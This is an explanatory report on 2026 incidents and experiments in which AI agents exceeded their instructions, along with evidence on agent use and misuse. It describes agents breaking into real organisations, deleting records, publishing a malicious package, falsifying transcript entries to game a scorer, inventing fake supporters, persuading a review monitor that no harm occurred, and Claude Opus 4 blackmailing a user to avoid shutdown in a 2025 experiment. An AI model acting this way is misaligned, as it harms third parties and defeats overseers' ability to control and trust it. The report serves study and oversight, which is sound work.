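Outsiders know a great deal about this case because OpenAI let investigators in, though on terms it set. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which was too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries falsified by the agents under investigation. The falsified entries METR found were small trials aimed at the scoring program, but METR could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

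OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report acknowledges any important removals. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or OpenAI's response. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a thorough investigation needs this kind of access, including the means to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

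### Anthropic's review of its old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within two days it had found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

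In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model could not reach its practice target and attacked the real company instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

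In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the main public registry for Python packages. To register an account, it first tried and failed to get money for a phone number. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's own security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

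In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real and unconnected to the exercise.

None of the victims had contacted Anthropic. The two organisations that it managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

### How Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model training. The company reasoned that Claude, having been told it was in a simulation, had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of it. The company also saw some hope in the research model's decision to stop, because that model was the newest of the three.

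In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its researchers restarted the runs from selected points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of the restarted runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised.

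Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It had seen milder forms of both before releasing the models, but its tests had not shown that the problems could be this serious.

The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The July review had missed this incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. The company has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

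Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a single agent that did not coordinate with others or try to hide what it had done. In AISI's tests, by contrast, Mythos 5 invented supporters and edited its own posts. Anthropic's assessment does not cover that incident, which the company plans to analyse separately. The difference may have arisen because AISI's agent met a person who objected, whereas nobody challenged the agents in Anthropic's tests while they were running.

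### What the cases have in common

| Case | Was internet access intended? | Did the agent have signs that its target was real? | Who detected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes, but it is unclear how the agent interpreted them | AISI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI, mainly a research model | No; the agents got around the controls | Yes, and agents acknowledged them | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
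| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No; the connection was open by mistake | Yes, and the agent recognised the company as real | Anthropic, months later in at least some runs |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No; the connection was open by mistake | Yes, but the agent explained them away | Anthropic, in the same review |
| Anthropic, research model | No; the connection was open by mistake | Yes; the agent misread them at first, then stopped | Anthropic, in the same review |

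Cutting off the agents' internet access would probably have prevented the AISI and Anthropic incidents, but it was not enough at OpenAI, where the agents found new ways out after staff blocked the old ones. An instruction to attack only fictional targets might also have helped, but the agents at OpenAI continued even after noting that their target was outside the task.

In every case, the agent had acted against a real target before anyone intervened. Anthropic's runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. A person who had to approve each action on an outside system would have had many chances to stop the runs, but capability tests deliberately omit this approval step.

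The Commons committee listed accessing government systems among the things agents had already done. An OpenAI agent, for example, opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

### Whether the disclosures served as publicity

Out-Law News reports that some commentators asked whether the developers' incidents were a publicity stunt. Announcing that a model has broken into another company also advertises that the model is very good at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models, and both chose what to publish. Anthropic, for instance, released only one transcript, saying it had to protect the organisations affected.

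AISI, a government body with no model to sell, reported similar conduct by models from the same two companies. AISI has some interest in reporting dangerous incidents, since they strengthen the case for an institute that studies them. But admitting that its own tests had targeted members of the public was embarrassing for a security institute, and Reuters independently checked the main episode.

The Hugging Face case is even harder to explain as a stunt, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion and went to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents. Anthropic's second account also made its models look worse than the first did.

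The companies may still have had a commercial motive for how they described these incidents. That suspicion is most useful for claims that only they can check, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether newer models have improved.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

The rates of agent misbehaviour calculated from the reports differ by a factor of roughly 1,900. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%.

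Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. AISI also ran a few very capable models on hard and sometimes faulty exercises, while Anthropic's figure covers a large and varied set of tests.

In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures may overstate the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left, so one agent's decision could have added several runs to the count.

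Ordinary use differs from all these tests because most users do not ask an agent to hack anything, and the public versions of the models have safeguards that the testers had switched off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its first three incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In August, AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

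Incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its own cases, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months before the company understood what they were doing. The reports show that frontier agents sometimes attack real targets that nobody authorised, even when they have evidence that the targets are real. To estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, researchers would need the number of ordinary runs and a way to find incidents that neither the operator nor the victim noticed.

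## Experiments on why agents exceed their instructions

Several explanations fit what the agents did in July 2026. Each makes a prediction that researchers can test:

- *The agent mistook reality for a test.* If so, clear evidence that the target is real should stop it.
- *Nobody told the agent the limits.* It should stop once it learns that an action is outside its task.
- *Training taught the agent to finish at almost any cost.* Facts about the target should then make little difference, while different training should make a large one.
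- *The agent recognises that the action is wrong and takes it anyway.* If researchers ask, it should say that the action is harmful, and it should still go ahead.

These explanations can overlap. For example, training that rewards finishing tasks could teach a model to conclude without good evidence that a target is fake, which would look like an honest mistake to an observer.

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the worst case in AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Both organisations re-ran parts of the episode with the details changed.

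### How AISI re-ran the attack

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) is about alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

On a long task, an agent's record can grow too long for the model to read at once. The scaffold then replaces the older part with a *compaction summary* of what the agent has done so far, and the model continues from that. Researchers can edit such a summary and see whether the model behaves differently. According to The Indian Express, AISI's method worked roughly like this:

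1. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions up to that point, inside a simulated copy of the original test.
2. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real human being with no connection to the test.
3. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They also asked whether the target was real.
4. They compared the model's actions with its answers and with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

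Mythos 5 attacked in almost all the runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Telling it that the target was a real person did not lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

This is hard to explain as a mistake about what was real, because correcting the mistake should have changed the behaviour. It fits better with the agent recognising the harm and proceeding anyway. However, asking a model whether an action is harmful makes it consider a question it might not have considered while working, so its answer shows only that it can recognise the harm, not that it did so before it acted.

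Another difficulty is that AISI's copy of the test was a simulation, so Mythos 5's conclusion that the people in it were simulated was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the model's reasons did not support that conclusion, and that it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

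### Motivated reasoning

AISI calls this pattern *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its approach to the task. The main evidence is that Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that its targets were simulated, but never bad arguments that they were real. A model that was simply poor at telling simulated targets from real ones should have made both kinds of mistake.

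A model could also make one-sided errors when it has nothing to gain from them. If it did most of its training tasks in simulations, it might expect every new task to be simulated, and so tend to mistake real tasks for simulations.

Anthropic tested something close to this in September, when it analysed the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry. Its researchers showed separate copies of the same model the outputs the agent had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. This suggests that something about the run, rather than a general expectation, had pushed the agent towards the wrong answer. But the agent's prompt had described the exercise as a simulation, which could partly explain the difference.

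Infobae reports that in the AISI incident, Mythos 5's reasoning treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real people. This is harder to explain innocently, because a general expectation of being in a simulation should have applied to everyone.

Anthropic also found several points in the package incident where Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. At those points, whether it was real seems to have had little influence on what the agent did. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state also gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than that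 state justified, or inconsistent with it.

Motivated reasoning also makes it harder to supervise agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews finished runs. It would have missed the package incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Another set of monitors, which can block actions while the agent is running, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

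The pattern also appears outside hacking exercises. In an earlier test of running a business, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

### Momentum

Anthropic restarted the original run from chosen points for its October analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from one of these points, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time under similar conditions. If missing instructions were the whole explanation, the other models should have attacked about as often as Mythos 5.

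The researchers also edited the agent's notes at different stages of the run. Infobae gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Stage of the run | What the researchers added | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of re-runs |
| Before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
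| During the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

A warning beforehand prevented most attacks, while similar information during an attack made almost no difference. Anthropic calls this "momentum". Once the agent was several steps into a strategy, it concluded from its own progress notes that the approach was settled, and it discounted later signs of harm.

The drop from 83% to 13% appears to contradict AISI's finding that such information did not help, but timing may explain the difference. AISI's summaries described what the agent had already done, so the model may already have had a plan in progress when it read the new information. If so, the best time to tell an agent about the people it could affect is before it has a plan, though a rate of 13% is still about one run in eight.

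Neither analysis found that the agent had goals of its own. Anthropic describes the fake identities as a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal tests, but says the agent was trying to solve its assigned task throughout.

### Missing limits and training

Missing instructions seem to matter more for some models than for others. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company it attacked was a legitimate target because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise. It hardly ever questioned this assumption, but it held back more often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised, so a sentence in the prompt about which systems were off limits might well have prevented that incident. AISI's results give less reason to expect that such a sentence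 would work on Mythos 5.

The idea that training rewarded agents for finishing tasks by any means is the hardest for outsiders to check, because only the developer can examine the training. Anthropic looked through its models' training runs and found examples of what it calls biased reasoning, which is much the same pattern. The examples did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding them. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning less common on a test the models had not trained on. Training therefore affects the behaviour, but Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

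The link is more direct for the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had deliberately trained it to be persistent. Customers also want persistence from an agent that has to find a cheap flight on a badly designed website. It is difficult to train an agent to keep trying within its limits but stop rather than exceed them.

Newer models have done better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

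The 30% figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Whenever the newer models took a harmful action, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might have behaved better towards real people. Some of the good behaviour in the other 70% might also have come from models that suspected they were being tested.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's models show similar behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a full simulation with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. The agent completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

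The newer model's rate was more than four times as high, but this does not mean it was four times as willing to overstep. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, so it would have completed more attacks even if both models had attempted them equally often. The distinction between willingness and skill is unimportant to the victims, but it matters for deciding whether a model's conduct has got worse.

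These rates are also not comparable with Mythos 5's 83%, because Anthropic measured that figure from a point in a run where the agent was already close to attacking.

In its October work, AISI also examined other models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a range of similar scenarios. It again found unsanctioned attacks, invalid justifications and conflicts between what the models said and did. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but they appeared in models from more than one developer, so a peculiarity of Anthropic's training cannot fully explain them.

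OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. Developers have an interest in making their models sound powerful, but giving up a planned release is an expensive way to do that. The decision doesn't show how often the model overstepped.

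### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Researchers were studying this kind of conduct before the July incidents, and their early experiments drew heavy criticism. The most famous was Anthropic's 2025 work on *agentic misalignment*, its term for harmful conduct that a model chooses while acting as an agent. In one scenario, an AI model could read a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

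Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that most press coverage failed to emphasise how hard the researchers had worked to get this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described closing off the model's other options one at a time. If it tried to email the chief executive, for instance, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane and out of reach. Lynch defended the approach as a way to educate people about the risks, and said the team had wanted the demonstration to be as shockingly harmful as possible.

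In July 2025, a group that included AISI researchers published a critique of such work, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025). It compares the work with animal research of the 1970s, when scientists excited by the prospect of talking to apes read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Transformer reports that the group criticised many of the studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and resting on weak or unclear theory, and said people often interpreted the results in exaggerated or unwarranted ways.

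The complaints are strongest when combined. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the scenario. Researchers who try 50 scenarios once each have a 92% chance of seeing misconduct at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). If they publish only the most striking transcript, readers cannot tell a rare accident from a strong tendency. Without a control condition, such as the same emails with no planned shutdown, readers also cannot tell whether the threat of shutdown affected the model's behaviour. Saying that the model "wanted to survive" then adds a motive that nobody has tested. A model trained on many stories about threatened machines might produce the same email because that is how such stories usually continue.

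Critics of AI regulation welcomed the paper. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed it showed that such tests were designed to grab headlines. His claim goes further than the paper's argument supports. A poorly controlled experiment is weak evidence that agents will misbehave, but it gives no reason to believe they won't.

### Which faults the newer experiments repair

The complaint about missing controls has the best answer, because AISI and Anthropic changed one part of the agent's record, left the rest alone and compared the results. They also tested other models in similar situations. They found that a warning helps before an attack but hardly at all during one, which no single transcript could have shown. The experiments also have a clearer theoretical purpose, because they help decide between rival explanations of the same behaviour.

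The scenarios are also less contrived in origin than the blackmail experiment. Nobody designed AISI's July test to produce deception or closed off the agent's honest options to see it lie, although faulty prompts had a similar effect in some runs. The later experiments recreated something that had already happened to real people. The setting was still unusual, because the agents were told to hack and ran without the usual filters. AISI acknowledges that motivated reasoning might not appear outside cybersecurity tests.

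Some work does cover other settings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One co-author works at AISI. These are case studies, which can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so the complaint about anecdotes still applies.

AISI and Anthropic have measured how often Mythos 5 exceeds its instructions, rather than relying on an anecdote. Re-running one episode many times, such as the one on GitHub, gives a precise rate for that episode but much less information about others. AISI's range of similar scenarios is therefore a better basis for general claims than Anthropic's re-runs of a single transcript.

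Some tests of conduct have also found little misbehaviour, and reporting such results makes it harder to accuse researchers of looking for a scandal. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research, which is inconvenient but not covert.

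Interpretation remains the weakest point. "Motivated reasoning" and "recklessness", Anthropic's word for pursuing a task despite possible harm, are terms for describing people, so they could suggest more about a model than the experiments show. AISI ties "motivated reasoning" to patterns that others can check, such as errors that all favour continuing, and a reader can accept those patterns without believing that the model has motives. But a model's chain of thought may leave out or misrepresent what determined the action, and AISI accepts that reading it cannot establish exactly what drove Mythos 5. That would take further experiments and more information about how Anthropic trained the model.

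## How agents are used outside the laboratory

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tests, including the tests that went wrong in July 2026. Evidence about ordinary use comes from public catalogues of the tools that developers build for agents, AI companies' records of their own customers, and investigations of crimes. Each source covers only part of what agents do.

### Counting the tools

An agent can act on the world only through its tools, so a catalogue of tools gives a rough idea of what agents might be doing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools in a collaboration between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Bank of England. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A developer packages one or more tools into a program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can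 then use them. AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, compares the standard to a universal plug.

Stein searched GitHub and a public registry for servers published between November 2024, when the standard came out, and February 2026. An AI model then sorted the tools into the classes used at NIST's workshop: perception, reasoning and action. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

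| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

People now download more tools for acting than for reading, although developers publish more tools for reading. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (AISI's summary gives 24% as the starting figure, but the paper gives 27% throughout.) Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

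Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of their downloads included the ability to act. A hijacked or mistaken agent can do far more with a browser than with a tool that only adds events to a calendar.

### Rating the stakes by occupation

To estimate how much harm an agent could do with a tool, Stein looked at the kind of job the tool supports. Stein used an AI model to match each tool to a task in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, then used existing tables to link the task to an occupation. In O\*NET surveys, workers report how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Stein treated occupations scoring below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and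 those above 75 as high-stakes.

Most action tools fell into the middle group, which includes jobs such as computer systems administration. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of all the tools, and servers mainly for this work received 90% of downloads. Finance was the main exception to the pattern, with more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. Stein also found a few high-stakes tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

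The rating describes the occupation and may not fit the tool. Medical tools in the catalogue process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so a doctor's rating overstates their stakes. The method can also understate the stakes. It rates software work as medium-stakes, but Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases by mistake, which can ruin a business.

Financial regulators worry that agents could make more high-risk payments. Many of the new payment tools move cryptocurrency, and such transfers can be impossible to reverse. Stein counted 47 servers able to make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. AISI's summary, which stops a month earlier, gives a rise from 46 to over 1,200. On Stein's figures, the number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. Agents therefore have far more ways to spend money,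 but the figures do not show that developers are turning towards payments in particular.

### What downloads cannot show

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study. Each download records somebody installing a server, which they may never use. A programmer who installs the same server on a new virtual computer every day adds a download each time, while a company that keeps its own copy, or connects to a server running elsewhere, adds none. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Stein also found a smaller share of IT tools in one registry's usage records (80% instead of 90%).

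The 65% figure also depends on how Stein assigned downloads to tools. Each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has nine tools for clicking and typing and one for reading the page, installing it adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only reads. The trend is more reliable than the figure itself, provided that the number of tools of each type per server stayed about the same.

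The catalogue contains no private tools. A bank has no reason to publish tools it builds for its own agents, so the study probably misses some of the most consequential uses. The catalogue is more useful for early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared there in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one to its chatbot users and eight months before OpenAI did.

Cohere (2026), an AI developer, collected 696,291 tools from seven directories in May 2026, almost four times Stein's total. Cohere searched more places than Stein did, so the difference overstates how much the number of tools grew in the three months between the counts. Cohere also says that its figures measure which tools are available, not which ones people use.

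### How much independence users allow

AI companies can observe use more directly because their customers' agents run on their models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 individual tool requests that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers timed how long Claude Code worked unattended before it finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest 1 in 1,000 of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The earlier growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been learning to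 trust the agent with larger jobs.

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

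This is plausible, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of safety. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The rate also doesn't show how often users should have stepped in but didn't.

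The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that it may not have asked at the right moments.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of requests from customers' agents. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, even though more can go wrong on complex tasks. Claude classified the requests because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data. In checks, it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

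Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions.

Claude also rated the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if it goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Independent cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, whereas executing financial trades counts as high-stakes under Stein's method. Some of the trades Claude rated may have been simulated, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests. Estimates of whether most agents do low-stakes or medium-stakes work therefore depend partly on who rates the work and what they can see.

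Use has grown since then. A later report from Anthropic, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### What developers disclose about safety

Outsiders who want to know how safe a particular agent is depend largely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with the developers. Developers released 24 of these agents, or gave them major new abilities as agents, in 2024 or 2025.

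The researchers rated each agent's autonomy on a scale that goes up to Level 5. Chat agents were at Levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 and 5, with few chances for the user to intervene partway through. According to the AI Agent Index website, business agents are at Level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them and at Levels 3 to 5 once the company starts using them. Someone who reviewed such an agent only at the design stage would see more human control than there is later.

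Developers shared far more about their products' features than about their safety. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) that newer agents could work longer without people, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems".

The Index measures what developers disclose, so a developer that publishes nothing about safety may still have tested its agent thoroughly. It covers agents available by December 2025 and does not reflect what companies have published since the July incidents. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Customers would have had little basis for comparing the agents' safety.

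### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Criminals and spies hide how they use agents, so most of what is known about malicious use comes from developers who detect it. The best-known case dates from mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases and stole private data. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking.

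Anthropic attributed 80–90% of the campaign's work to Claude. People chose the targets, built the system that ran the attacks, and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also invented login details and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers doubted this account, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) collected some of their objections. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that they had found agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help, and automated attacks little better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". He also complained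 that Anthropic had released no technical traces of the attack, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. Other defenders could have used such traces to look for the same attackers and check the story. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* notes that some researchers suspected the announcement was marketing. Having to correct the announcement the next day also hurt Anthropic's credibility. The original said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second.

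The objection about ability is now much weaker, because models completed AISI's simulated attacks without help in 2026, but this doesn't prove that a weaker model did so in 2025.

The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how the work was measured. If it is a share of individual steps, six human decisions among several thousand requests would leave the AI with more than 99% of the work. The result could be quite different if the work is measured by the hours a human team would have needed. In either case, people decided whom to attack. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can take over most of the labour of an attack, as the threat analysis predicted, but weaker evidence that it can replace the attackers' judgement.

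Anthropic has since reported many more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic also argues that AI has largely removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their own technical skill.

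These reports cannot show how common misuse is. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. It also sees only misuse of its own models, and only by attackers it catches. Nobody has a comparable view of attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

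On 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, detected a cyberattack and took down many of its online services as a precaution. Millions of people use these services. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer helplines.

When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the attack with a committee of MPs on 30 November, he said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", citing the "speed and nature of the activity" that officials had observed. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reports the same remarks but describes only signs that AI tools "may have facilitated" the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic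 finding, and that officials have not named the tools or methods.

For now, the attack counts as a probable case of AI assistance. Burnham did not claim that an agent had acted without direction, and nothing made public so far shows that one did. The term "AI-enabled" could describe an agent that carried out most of the attack by itself, or a person who used a chatbot to prepare and then did everything else by hand. The attack's speed does not show which happened, because ordinary software can also attack faster than any human.

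WSOC-TV carried an Associated Press report on 30 November that the authorities had not yet determined who was behind the attack. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that a minister later refused to rule out the involvement of a foreign state.

The harm seems to have been mostly disruption. The Department for Work and Pensions said in its notice of 2 December that regular payments were unaffected and that it had no evidence that customer data had been lost, though its investigation was continuing. It had restored Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, and the state pension service came back about a week after the attack.

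Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some of that increase could come from investigators looking harder for AI, and the reports of his remarks give no underlying numbers. But the NCSC had independently reported a marked rise since September, including attacks that combined AI models with conventional hacking tools. IBTimes UK reports that these attacks exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. But they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. An organisation that was slow to fix known weaknesses might once have escaped because no attacker had time for it, but cheap agents make that less likely.

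### From software to work with higher stakes

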